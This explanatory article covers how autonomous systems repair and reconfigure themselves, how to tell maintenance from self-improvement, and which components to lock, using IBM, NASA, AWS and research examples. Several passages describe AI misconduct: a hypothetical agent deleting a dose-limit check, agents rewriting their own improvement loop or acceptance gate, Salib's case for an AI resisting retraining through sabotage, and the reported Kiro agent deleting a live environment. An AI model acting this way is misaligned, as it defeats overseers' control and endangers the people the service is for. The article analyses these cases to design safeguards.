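# Self-repair and self-configuration in autonomous systems, and which components should be locked against automatic change

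## How autonomous systems repair and configure themselves

Self-repair, in computing, means that a system detects a fault in itself and acts to remove it without human direction. Self-configuration means that a system chooses or changes its own settings, components or connections. Both are in everyday use. Cloud platforms restart programs that crash, and AI agents now write new code to fix software while it runs. Such a system can also alter the parts that keep it safe, sometimes as a side effect of a successful repair. Its designers therefore have to decide which components no automatic process may change, so they need to know what kinds of changes these systems make.

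### IBM's autonomic computing programme

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from IBM, which launched its autonomic computing programme in 2001. In a manifesto that October, IBM warned that software was becoming too complex for people to manage, with some installations running to tens of millions of lines of code that skilled staff had to install, tune and maintain. The name refers to the autonomic nervous system, which governs heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. Two IBM researchers, Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, set out the programme in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). Administrators would state high-level objectives, and the systems would manage themselves. Kephart wrote in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (2005) that Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft had related programmes.

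IBM defined four properties of a self-managing system. Under self-configuration, a new component registers itself and the rest of the system adjusts to it, following policies that specify what people want but not how to achieve it. Self-optimisation continually tunes the system's parameters. A large database may have hundreds of them, and few people know how to set them well. Self-healing detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults in hardware or software. Self-protection defends against attacks and against cascading failures that self-healing has not corrected.

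Kephart and Chess illustrated self-healing with an accounting system that upgrades itself by installing five new modules. Minutes later, automatic regression tests (which rerun old cases to check whether anything has broken) find faulty output in three of the modules, and the system immediately returns to its old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and the dependencies between modules to infer which of the three caused the fault, and sends a ticket to a software developer, who debugs it. For other faults, the system would look for a known patch that matched the diagnosis and install it, or alert a programmer if there was none, so even this ambitious vision relied on people to write the patches.

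### The repair loop

Kephart and Chess divide each self-managing unit into a managed element and an autonomic manager. The managed element, which might be a printer, a database or a whole application, does the ordinary work. The autonomic manager watches and changes it by repeating four steps that share a store of knowledge: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Engineers call this cycle MAPE-K, where K stands for knowledge. A plainer name is "repair loop", because the system uses the cycle to maintain itself.

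The manager first monitors the shop through sensors that collect its response times, processor and memory use, and network traffic. One broken part can set off alarms in many others, so some systems covered in *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) add a layer that compares the timing of the alarms to find the original failure.

*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step, analysis, as checking whether the system is meeting its goals and, if not, evaluating ways to adapt it.

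Planning turns the analysis into a series of changes, and designers can base it on rules, goals or a utility function. The simplest planner is a list of rules, such as adding a web server if nearly all responses take longer than two seconds and spare machines are available. Such rules are easy to write, but two of them can require conflicting actions, and the conflict may become apparent only when the system is running. A goal policy specifies the acceptable states, such as a response time under two seconds, and the manager works out how to reach one. If no acceptable state is within reach, the policy provides no way to rank the unacceptable ones. A utility function solves that problem by assigning a number to every state, but someone has to quantify everything that matters.

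The manager carries out the plan through effectors, the controls it uses to act on the managed element. Effectors can make coarse changes, such as adding a server to a cluster, or fine ones, such as changing one configuration parameter.

The shared knowledge is often a model of the system's components and their connections. A manager can try a change on the model first and drop it if the result breaks a constraint. Huebscher and McCann point out that this check guarantees nothing unless the model matches the real system, and that the model always lags a little. A plan to relieve an overloaded server can therefore arrive after the overload has passed.

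### Correcting towards a desired state

Many working systems skip most of the diagnosis and correct differences between their actual state and a desired state. CNCF's *Self Healing*, a glossary entry from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, defines self-healing this way. Kubernetes' *Controllers*, part of the documentation for a widely used system that runs programs across many machines, compares the process to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring a room closer to the temperature a person has set. In Kubernetes, an operator might ask for three running copies of a program. If one crashes, a controller detects that only two are running and starts another, without needing to identify the cause of the crash.

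This method is robust and takes few resources, but it can leave the underlying fault in place. For example, Kubernetes can restart a program that keeps crashing, but according to its documentation, people must deal with the fault separately.

The operator's request for three copies is a simple example of a reference specification, a description of how the system should behave that is set in advance from outside the repair loop. A Kubernetes controller typically reads its desired state from one kind of record and changes another kind, so it does not normally rewrite the target when it corrects a fault.

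### Kinds of repair, from least to most change

A restart changes the least, because the same program starts again with the same settings and loses only its temporary memory. Failover moves the work to a spare, such as another copy of the program, another machine or another thruster. Rollback returns software or settings to an earlier saved state, as in the accounting example. All three use something that already existed and that someone has probably tested.

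New settings go further, because they may combine parameters in a way nobody has tried. New code goes further still, because it can change what the program does, not only how fast it runs or on which machine. Retraining or replacing a machine-learning model is the most sweeping repair on the list. A model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, so an engineer cannot review the changes line by line, and a change that fixes one fault may alter responses to unrelated inputs.

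Huebscher and McCann say that healing of any kind must not harm the system further, for example by adding bugs or losing vital settings. This condition gets harder to meet as the repairs get larger.

### Systems that configure themselves

NASA's Livingstone program is an early and unusually well-documented case of self-configuration. Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, designed it for space probes, which may meet far more combinations of failures than engineers can list before launch. Their example is a spacecraft with two main engines, which draw fuel and oxidiser through a network of valves. Some valves open and close freely, while pyro valves fire once and can never change again. If the left engine overheats, the right engine can still provide thrust through several combinations of valves, and the best combination fires the fewest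 pyro valves.

Livingstone finds that combination from a model of the parts. The model contains a finite set of variables, such as the mode of each valve, and a set of transitions. A transition τ takes a state *s* to a set τ(*s*) of states that may follow it. Each component has one nominal transition, for correct working, and one or more failure transitions. The program runs in two stages:

1. Mode identification works out which states the spacecraft could be in, given the commands so far and the sensor readings.
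2. Mode reconfiguration looks for a set of commands that would reach the goal in the next step from every one of those possible states, and prefers the cheapest.

Nobody has to write a rule that covers an overheated left engine. Engineers describe how each part behaves, and the program derives the response.

Livingstone flew in May 1999 as part of Remote Agent, the software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe during a short experiment. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists four simulated faults. When a camera was stuck on, Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the lost power. It also reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped responding, correctly traced a fault to a sensor rather than the device it monitored, and switched to other thrusters when one was stuck off.

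Remote Agent also had a real fault, which it did not repair. It failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule because two parts of its own code were each waiting for the other. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that this had not happened once in thousands of chances on the ground. Engineers found the cause within the day and wrote a patch, but the mission's managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough. The team instead ran a new six-hour plan on the unpatched software, and the experiment met all its objectives. Throughout the experiment, a single command from the ground or from the probe's ordinary flight software could have disabled Remote Agent completely.

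Self-configuration can also change a program's internal structure. Software in Dana, a research programming language, consists of small blocks, each of which declares the functions it provides and the functions it needs from other blocks. A separate program starts at the main block, finds every block that could meet each need, and does the same for those blocks until it has listed every complete program it could assemble. For one simple web server, the list had 42 entries, which differed in how they stored and compressed pages. A learning algorithm tries them on live traffic, swapping blocks while the server runs, and settles on whichever responds fastest. Given the same requests, it chose different designs on data-centre machines and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Livingstone uses a model to work out a configuration, whereas this system needs almost no model and learns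 by trial. In both systems, people supply the parts and define what counts as success.

### Repairs that nobody listed in advance

Language models loosened the first of those limits. *Towards Agentic Runtime Healing* (2024) describes earlier self-healing software as a set of predefined strategies: restarting, returning to a checkpoint, modifying the input, or trying another method. When an error occurs that the program's developers did not anticipate, the paper's system, Healer, passes the error message and the program's current state to a language model and runs the code the model writes in reply. A follow-up benchmark, *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (2026), moved from small competition programs to real software projects, covering 265 errors from 18 of them. It also added a safeguard, because running newly generated code inside a live program carries its own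 risks.

Better diagnosis accounts for part of the gain. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injected faults into AI agents that use software tools and compared three recovery methods. Agents that classified the cause of a fault and chose a matching recovery completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for agents that simply retried and 93.8% for agents that planned again from scratch. The gap widened under heavy stress, where the figures were 97.3%, 86.7% and 85.2%. Targeted recovery also did best when every method had the same number of attempts. The experimenters chose the faults, so the percentages may not carry over to a live service.

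The repair loop now has more stages. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes eight, including one that decides whether a human must confirm the repair, one that verifies the repair afterwards, and one that records the episode so that the next incident can be handled faster. Fixed rules handle known failures, and language models handle those where diagnosis depends on context. In *VIGIL* (2025), one agent's only job is to maintain another. When VIGIL's own diagnostic tool broke, VIGIL reported the exact error, fell back on a substitute diagnosis and planned the tool's repair.

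Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its DevOps Agent, a commercial product that investigates incidents, generally available in 2026 (InfoQ, *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation*, 2026). AWS says on its blog that one customer, Property Finder, now gets from the first alert to a proposed code fix in 14 minutes, where detection alone used to take two or three days.

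### A hospital's medicine-ordering service

For example, an AI agent might monitor a hospital's medicine-ordering service day and night and repair it when it fails. Doctors enter orders into the service, which checks each dose and sends the result to the pharmacy.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Server settings | Fix how many copies of the service run and how long each waits for a reply |
| Application code | Takes orders from doctors and passes them to the pharmacy |
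| Tests | Send trial orders with known right answers through the service after each change |
| Dose-limit check | Blocks any order above the maximum safe dose for that patient |
| Agent's permissions | List the files the agent may edit and the commands it may run |
| Logs | Record orders, faults and everything the agent does |
| Model | The language model that reads the logs and chooses a repair |

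If orders start to time out, the agent could restart the service, move it to a spare server, roll back last week's update, lengthen the time limit or rewrite the slow code. It could also delete the dose-limit check, which would stop the timeouts if the check was slowing the orders down.

Suppose the hospital's reference specification requires that every valid order reach the pharmacy within five seconds and that no overdose get through. Self-maintenance is a change the system makes to itself to bring the service back to that specification. Self-improvement is a change the system makes to itself that raises the service's capability beyond the specification, or that changes the specification. Real repairs do not always fit neatly into one category. A locked component is one that authorised people can change but the system's automatic processes cannot. The dose-limit check is an obvious candidate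 for locking. The editable part is everything the system may change about itself.

An acceptance check tests whether one repair or change succeeded, for example by placing a trial order for a child's dose of paracetamol. The acceptance gate is the component that runs these checks and accepts or rejects each proposed change. Its false acceptance rate is the share of harmful changes it lets through. If the agent proposes 50 harmful changes and two pass, the rate is 4%. Drift is a gradual change in behaviour that builds up over many individually accepted changes. For example, the agent might add a tenth of a second to the waiting time in each of 40 repairs, each too small to fail a check, and leave doctors waiting four seconds longer than at the start.

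## Telling maintenance from self-improvement

A change that a system makes to itself needs more approval if it is self-improvement than if it is maintenance. A hospital can let its agent restart a crashed server at night without asking anyone, but it would want to be consulted before the agent switched itself to a more powerful model, even in response to a fault. Both changes begin with an alarm and end with a working service, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by cause or outcome.

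### Four questions

Four questions settle most cases:

1. Did a reference specification exist before the change?
2. Did someone outside the repair loop set it?
3. Does the process stop changing things once the system meets the specification?
4. Does measured capability end no higher than the old baseline?

A change is maintenance if it meets four conditions. It must return the system to an earlier specification, and the system must not have written that specification, because a system that writes its own can make any change count as a repair. The process must stop once the specification is met, since continuing would serve some other purpose. Finally, the system must end up no more capable than before. If it is more capable, it has improved, whatever prompted the change.

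The old baseline is the system's capability when it last worked properly. Every successful repair looks like an improvement when compared with the broken state. Suppose the hospital's agent normally solves 80 of 100 practice faults, falls to 30 after a bad update, and scores 81 after repairing itself. It has gained 51 points on its broken state but only one on its healthy state, and one point could easily be luck. The hospital therefore needs a margin for error, *m*. If *b* is the healthy score and *a* is the score after the change, the change passes when *a* ≤ *b* + *m*. For 100 independent faults and a true success rate of 80%, the score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so a margin of two standard deviations is 8. The agent's score of 81 passes, as would any score up to 88. The hospital should keep comparing new scores with the original 80, because if it compared each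 one with the latest score, the agent could drift upwards in steps that each fit inside the margin.

This works only if the specification sets upper limits on capability as well as minimum performance requirements. Most specifications set only minimum requirements. For example, an order that must arrive within five seconds is allowed to arrive in one. The hospital also needs upper limits for the agent itself, such as a list of the models it may run and the commands it may use.

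### When the agent's model becomes unavailable

Suppose the company that hosts the agent's language model has an outage. The agent can no longer read logs or choose repairs, but it has a small fallback program that can connect it to a different model. It has three options.

| Switch | Kind of change | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Same model on another host | Maintenance | In advance, for a list of named hosts |
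| Older model | Maintenance, if the agent still meets its specification | In advance, after tests on the current service |
| Stronger model | Self-improvement | From a person, before the switch |

Switching to another host is ordinary failover if that host runs the same model. Hosts sometimes run a compressed version to save money, or add their own filters and instructions, so the hospital should check each host's model version and settings before listing it. The hospital should also check that the host may lawfully receive any patient data in the logs. After that, the agent can switch without asking and record the switch.

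Switching to an older model may be unsafe, even though it lowers the agent's capability. The service has probably changed since the hospital last used that model, and an older model may also be worse at following restrictions. The hospital should test the model against the current service and limit what it can do, perhaps to restarts and failovers, while a person on call handles the harder repairs. If the model still cannot meet the specification, the service is degraded and somebody needs to know at once.

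With the stronger model, the agent would meet its specification but also exceed its old baseline. It might get around a restriction that had held only because the previous model was not capable enough to do so. The hospital should rerun its tests and review the agent's permissions before allowing the switch, and use one of the other options in the meantime. It could also do that work before any outage and name the stronger model as a standby. People would then have already approved the improvement and changed the specification, and the agent would only be carrying out their decision.

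### Changes that are hard to classify

Self-optimisation, one of the four properties IBM set out, can be either maintenance or self-improvement. A tuner is doing maintenance if it adjusts the length of a queue until orders arrive within five seconds and then stops. If it keeps looking for the fastest setting, it never finishes, so it is improving the system, though often harmlessly. Engineers can allow this second kind of tuning by limiting it to a few parameters and a safe range for each, so that they have approved every setting it could reach.

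Retraining after the environment changes is harder to classify. Suppose the agent uses a small model to sort faults by cause, and the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% when the hospital replaces its logging software. Retraining it to 95% restores an old target, as maintenance does, but somebody has to decide the correct answers for the new logs. If the agent decides them itself, it is writing part of its own specification. The retrained model may also behave differently on faults it used to handle well. The hospital can call this maintenance only if people supply or check the answers and a wider set of tests shows no unexpected gain.

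A patch that fixes a fault can also make the system faster than it has ever been. For example, a patch that ends timeouts might also cut the normal order time from three seconds to one. If the patch only removed a duplicate database query, it is still maintenance, because the specification sets no minimum waiting time and the patch gives the agent no new abilities. The speed-up is still a reason to read the patch, because deleting the dose-limit check would also make orders faster.

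The repair loop itself can also break, as it did when VIGIL's diagnostic tool failed. Restoring such a tool to its last working version is maintenance, but rewriting it to recognise more kinds of fault is self-improvement and affects every later repair. Changing the acceptance gate is more serious still, because the gate sets the standard for success. Calling that change a repair would be circular, because the system would be judging the change by the standard that the change itself introduced.

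### Agents that edit their own improvement procedure

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took changes to the loop much further. A hyperagent is a program that can edit itself. It contains a task agent, which does work such as grading a mathematics solution, and a meta agent, which rewrites the code of both. The design extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that modifies itself but cannot change the procedure that picks what to improve next.

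Each run started from a very simple program built around a language model, and the model's parameters never changed. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. The parent wrote a modified version of itself, and the system scored that version and added it to the archive. One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted a paper, and median accuracy over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71 after 100 rounds. On designing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, the median score rose from 0.06 to 0.372. When the researchers kept the original meta agent throughout, the medians were 0 and 0.213.

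The starting score of 0 exaggerates the first gain. The initial agent did not give its answers in the required format, so it would have scored 0 however well it judged the papers. By itself, fixing the format looks much like a repair.

The researchers took hyperagents from earlier runs, froze their meta agents and gave them 50 rounds to produce graders for Olympiad-level mathematics, which they had never worked on. The median gain was 0.63, compared with 0 for the original meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.62, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.10, so nearly all the benefit came from a better procedure for making improvements. Among other things, the meta agents had written a tracker that compared scores across generations and a memory of which changes had worked.

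By the four questions, this is clearly self-improvement. People set the measure of success in advance, but it was a score to maximise, with no point at which the work was finished, and each run continued until it had used up its rounds. Capability ended far above the baseline. It is less clear whether such gains make later gains come faster. When Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.64 and a fresh start reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. They do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

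### Whether anyone can police the line

A critic could object that maintenance and self-improvement differ only in name. An agent that can rewrite slow code to fix a fault can use the same tools to make itself a better programmer, and a reviewer may not be able to tell the two edits apart. The hyperagents began with a command line and a file editor, roughly what the hospital's agent needs for repairs. The agent's supplier also has a reason to describe upgrades as repairs if repairs need less approval.

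The critic is right that one mechanism does both maintenance and self-improvement, but the hospital doesn't have to sort edits by how they look. It can control the target by deciding who may write the specification and where the process must stop, and it can control permissions by deciding which files, models and commands the process can reach.

Zhang and colleagues used controls of this kind in their experiments. A hyperagent could edit all of its own code, but in the main experiments it could not change how the system selected parents or scored results, and it had no access to the final test tasks. It ran in an isolated environment without general internet access. The researchers say that keeping selection and scoring fixed made the experiments safer and more stable, though it limited how far the system could modify itself.

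Their results also show the limits of this reply. The hyperagents improved a great deal under a scoring system they could not change, because a protected target limits capability only if it has a stopping point. The memory they built for themselves could be a plain file of notes, which many repair agents are allowed to keep. Controlling targets and permissions can stop a system from redefining success, but the hospital still has to measure capability to know whether it has increased.

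### Repair and "substantial modification" in EU law

Product safety law has a similar problem, because an authority or manufacturer assesses a product once and people then repair and alter it for years. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets the rules for machinery. It replaces an older directive and applies in full from 20 January 2027, according to cegate's guide for manufacturers, *The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

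Under this regulation, a "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change, made after a machine has gone on sale or into use, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, so that the machine needs either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough. Repair and maintenance do not count if the machine still complies with the safety requirements.

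Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again, unless they are a private user altering their own machine. The regulation places these duties on a "natural or legal person", so if a machine modifies itself, somebody may have to work out which company carried out the modification. Under the preamble, manufacturers should assess in advance the risks from foreseen software updates and any intended evolution in the machine's behaviour after sale.

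The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also uses the term "substantial modification" for AI systems. It means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented beforehand do not count. As datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, other companies can become subject to the provider's obligations by substantially modifying a high-risk system.

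In July 2026 the EU amended the Act without touching that definition, but it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in its Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under EU safety law.

It also moves AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into the machinery rules. The European Commission must add comparable requirements to those rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

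A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant EU AI Act rules start to apply is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A large enough automatic change could therefore bring an exempt system under the rules, but it remains unclear how large that change must be. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

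Both laws classify a change by whether somebody planned it and whether it affects safety or, under the AI Act, the system's purpose. Greater capability is not a criterion in either law. A provider could document in advance that a system will become much better at its task, and the improvement would not be a substantial modification. A badly done repair that created a new hazard could be one, even if it didn't improve the machine at all. The hospital therefore needs to ask the legal question separately, because a change can pass all four questions and still require a new assessment.

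### Thresholds in AI laboratories' safety frameworks

AI laboratories use "self-improvement" to mean something much larger than a single change. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined it as a system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. A model reached the "High" threshold if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research. OpenAI would infer this from either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

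The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic revises the policy, so a reviewer should check the current wording.

The thresholds measure what a model could do for AI research as a whole, whether or not it ever changes itself. The hospital's agent could switch to a stronger model without coming near any of them. The thresholds help a laboratory decide when to add safeguards to a model, but not whether last night's patch was a repair.

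### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself may have good reason not to. Just as researchers worry that a highly capable AI might not share human goals, he says, an AI should worry that an improved version of itself might not share its current goals. Concern about self-improvement usually rests on the opposite expectation, that an AI would improve itself if it could because greater capability helps with almost any goal. Salib uses an AI's "reasons" and "fears" only as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

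His main example is an AI trained to make paper clips. Training rewards whatever tends to produce paper clips, so the AI may come to value bending metal into shape rather than paper clips themselves. Suppose it trains a better successor with the same reward. The successor may discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but by the original AI's values it wastes metal that could have been bent. Copying the reward doesn't ensure that the successor shares the original AI's goals, because what matters is the goals each system learned, and nobody knows how to read those from billions of parameters.

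Something similar has happened in practice. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys where keys were always scarce. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Salib argues that an AI's behaviour will depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and giving a successor the goals it wants. He expects recognition to come first, since most people can grasp the danger but few can advance the state of the art in AI. He expects control over a successor's goals to come last, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build a capable one with the right goals. An AI that developed in this order would hold off improving itself until it could control its successor's goals. Salib predicts that AI progress would therefore level off at around human ability, at least if the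 AIs had any influence over it.

Readers of a shorter version objected that many upgrades look safe, such as running on faster processors, adding a calculator or a search engine, or making small changes and keeping backups. Salib conceded part of this and narrowed his claim to improvements that could plausibly change a system's goals in unplanned ways. This is a large concession, because the hyperagents improved greatly with the same language model, which suggests that a system may be able to improve a lot without being retrained. The hyperagents don't directly test his argument, however, because their designers told them to improve.

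The narrower claim lets us apply Salib's argument to repair. A restart, a rollback or a move to another host leaves the system's learned goals as they were, so the argument gives an AI no reason to avoid such repairs. It has some reason to want them, since a broken system is bad at pursuing any goal. Retraining can change what the system has learned to value, even if it only restores an old level of accuracy and so counts as maintenance. Switching to an older model also replaces the learned goals, although a weaker replacement is less able to act on its own. The argument therefore divides changes by whether they put the system's goals at risk, and some repairs do.

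He replied that a system whose goals had changed would not want to return to a backup, because it would want to keep its new goals. The same reasoning applies to repairs. If he is right, rollback protects the hospital only when the agent cannot block it.

The argument also gives an AI a reason to resist retraining by people. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human efforts to build more powerful ones, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code, and he thinks this could protect humanity. But a hospital that needed to retrain a faulty agent would have to treat such sabotage as another fault.

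## Limiting what an automatic repair may do

A repair meant only to restore the reference specification can still make the fault worse. Classifying it as maintenance determines who must approve it, but does not protect against a wrong diagnosis, stale information or a repair that goes too far. Designers therefore also limit what a repair may do, and past failures are the best guide to which limits a system needs.

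### An old plan overwrites a new one

DynamoDB is an AWS database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs reach it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take a request. These addresses change so often that AWS uses software to update the records. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how, on the night of 19 October 2025, that software emptied the record for DynamoDB's main domain name in the Northern Virginia region and then could not refill it.

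A program called the DNS Planner monitored DynamoDB's load balancers, the machines that spread requests across servers, and regularly wrote a new plan showing which load balancers each address should lead to. Programs called DNS Enactors applied the plans to one address after another. AWS ran three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, so that updates would continue if one failed. Before an Enactor started on a plan, it checked once that the plan was newer than the last one in use.

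That single check was not enough:

1. One Enactor ran unusually slowly and had to retry its update at several addresses.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up process, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At about the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it started but was now out of date.
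5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and every numerical address in the record disappeared.

Engineers call this kind of error a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept every Enactor from applying further plans, so people had to repair the record by hand. The record went empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified DNS as the source at 12:38 a.m., and by 1:15 a.m. temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as old copies of the record expired.

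An automatic repair should check the conditions it depends on immediately before each step. Those conditions can still change between the check and the action, so the safest design combines the two into a single operation, in which the address book rejects a plan older than the one it already holds. The clean-up process also needed to check that no address was using the plan it was about to delete.

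The hospital's agent could make the same mistake over several minutes. Suppose it finds a spare server idle at 2:00 a.m., spends six minutes on its diagnosis, and moves the ordering service there just after the nightly backup has started on that server. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, list stale information among the ways an AI network manager can fail while the service still looks healthy. They propose that the manager record how fresh its information was when it made each plan. They also propose that every retried action carry the same identifier as the first attempt, so that the receiver can recognise a duplicate and carry out the action only once. A medicine order without such an identifier might reach the pharmacy twice.

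### Failover that removed healthy machines

The outage continued after DynamoDB was restored and lasted until 2:20 p.m. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, had a manager program that kept a "lease" on each physical server and renewed it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring all night. When the database came back, the manager tried to renew them across the whole region. It made no progress because there were so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, and further attempts joined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, its engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines to clear the queues. By 5:28 a.m. the manager held all its leases again.

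The delay created a backlog of network settings for newly started machines, which caused a different repair process to remove healthy machines from service. AWS's network load balancers regularly test the machines behind them and stop sending traffic to any that fail. That morning they were testing new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. Healthy machines alternately failed and passed the test, so the load balancers repeatedly removed and restored them. This overloaded the testing system, and the resulting delays triggered automatic failover between groups of data centres. The failover took more capacity out of service, leaving some customers without enough to carry their traffic.

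AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. its engineers turned off automatic failover, which returned all the healthy machines to service and ended the connection errors. They turned failover back on at 2:09 p.m.

Failover works well when failures are few and unrelated. If one machine in twenty fails a test, it is probably broken, but if fifteen fail within a minute, the test or the network is more likely at fault. A cap on how much a repair may remove can let it take out the one machine but not all fifteen, without diagnosing the cause. AWS said it was adding such a cap, which limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed tests cause a failover.

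The hospital can work out its own cap from demand. If each copy of the ordering service can handle *c* orders a minute and doctors send at most *d*, the service needs *d*/*c* copies, rounded up, and failover may remove only the rest. With six copies, 100 orders a minute each and a peak of 350, it needs four and can spare two. If a third copy fails its test, the agent should leave it running and call somebody. Sometimes that copy really will be broken, and some orders will fail because the cap kept it in service, but without the cap a faulty test could shut down the whole service.

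Rate limits help in the same way. If the manager had limited how many leases it tried to renew at once, each attempt might have finished. AWS planned to limit incoming work in another part of EC2 based on queue length.

AWS also disabled the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide, although only one region had failed, because the same race condition could have occurred anywhere. It said it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before turning the automation back on. An operator can disable a repair loop only if the service can run without it, at least temporarily, so designers need to provide for this in advance.

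### A safe mode that left a battery in the sun

Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter launched in 1996, stopped transmitting in November 2006 after its own fault protection put it in a position where its batteries could not stay charged. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, traces the loss to operators' attempt to correct a mismatch that had no practical effect. The spacecraft had two redundant control systems that were supposed to hold identical settings. In September 2005, operators updated the direction in which its main antenna should point in an emergency, but entered the number with slightly different precision on each system. The team noticed the difference in a later memory readout and, in June 2006, sent a correction, but to the wrong memory addresses.

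The misdirected correction disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna's emergency direction. Neither error caused trouble for five months. Then, on 2 November, controllers sent a command to turn the panels away from the sun, to control the spacecraft's temperature:

1. One panel, no longer restrained by its software limits, drove against its physical stop.
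2. The fault protection wrongly diagnosed a stuck joint and put the spacecraft into its contingency mode, the state in which it was supposed to wait safely for help.
3. The spacecraft's orientation in that mode exposed one of its two batteries directly to the sun.
4. The battery overheated, and the power software misread the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut charging short on every orbit.
5. The other battery could not carry the full load, and both ran down, probably within 12 hours.

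The second corrupted setting pointed the antenna away from Earth, so controllers could not learn of the heat or the failing power. The last message they received listed many alarms but showed the panel turning freely on its backup controller.

Each automatic response would have suited the fault it was meant for, but nothing checked the combination. According to NASA, the programmed safety response did not ensure that the spacecraft's orientation was thermally safe. A fallback mode needs to obey at least the same safety rules as normal operation, because it takes over when something has already gone wrong. Erman and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI-run networks, in which a fallback mode may do less, automate less or use older data, but must never silently weaken safeguards for safety, authorisation or audit. They present a design and a plan for testing it, but no measurements of how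 well the rule works.

For example, the hospital might have a simple order form for when the main application fails. The form must still send every order through the dose-limit check. If the check itself is down, the form should hold orders for a pharmacist to review, even though this is slower. A fallback must handle components that return wrong answers as well as those that return no answer. During the AWS outage, the company's support site moved to another region as planned, but a subsystem there returned invalid account data and locked legitimate customers out. AWS had designed the site to bypass that subsystem if its responses failed, but these responses arrived normally despite the invalid data.

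NASA's board recommended checking contingency modes for the risk of overheating and reviewing non-routine changes to stored data more thoroughly before sending them. The hospital should also deliberately switch to its order form a few times a year, because a setting that matters only in an emergency can be wrong for months before anyone notices.

### An agent with an engineer's permissions

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro, an AWS AI coding agent, had caused an outage at AWS the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported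 that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that was normally required.

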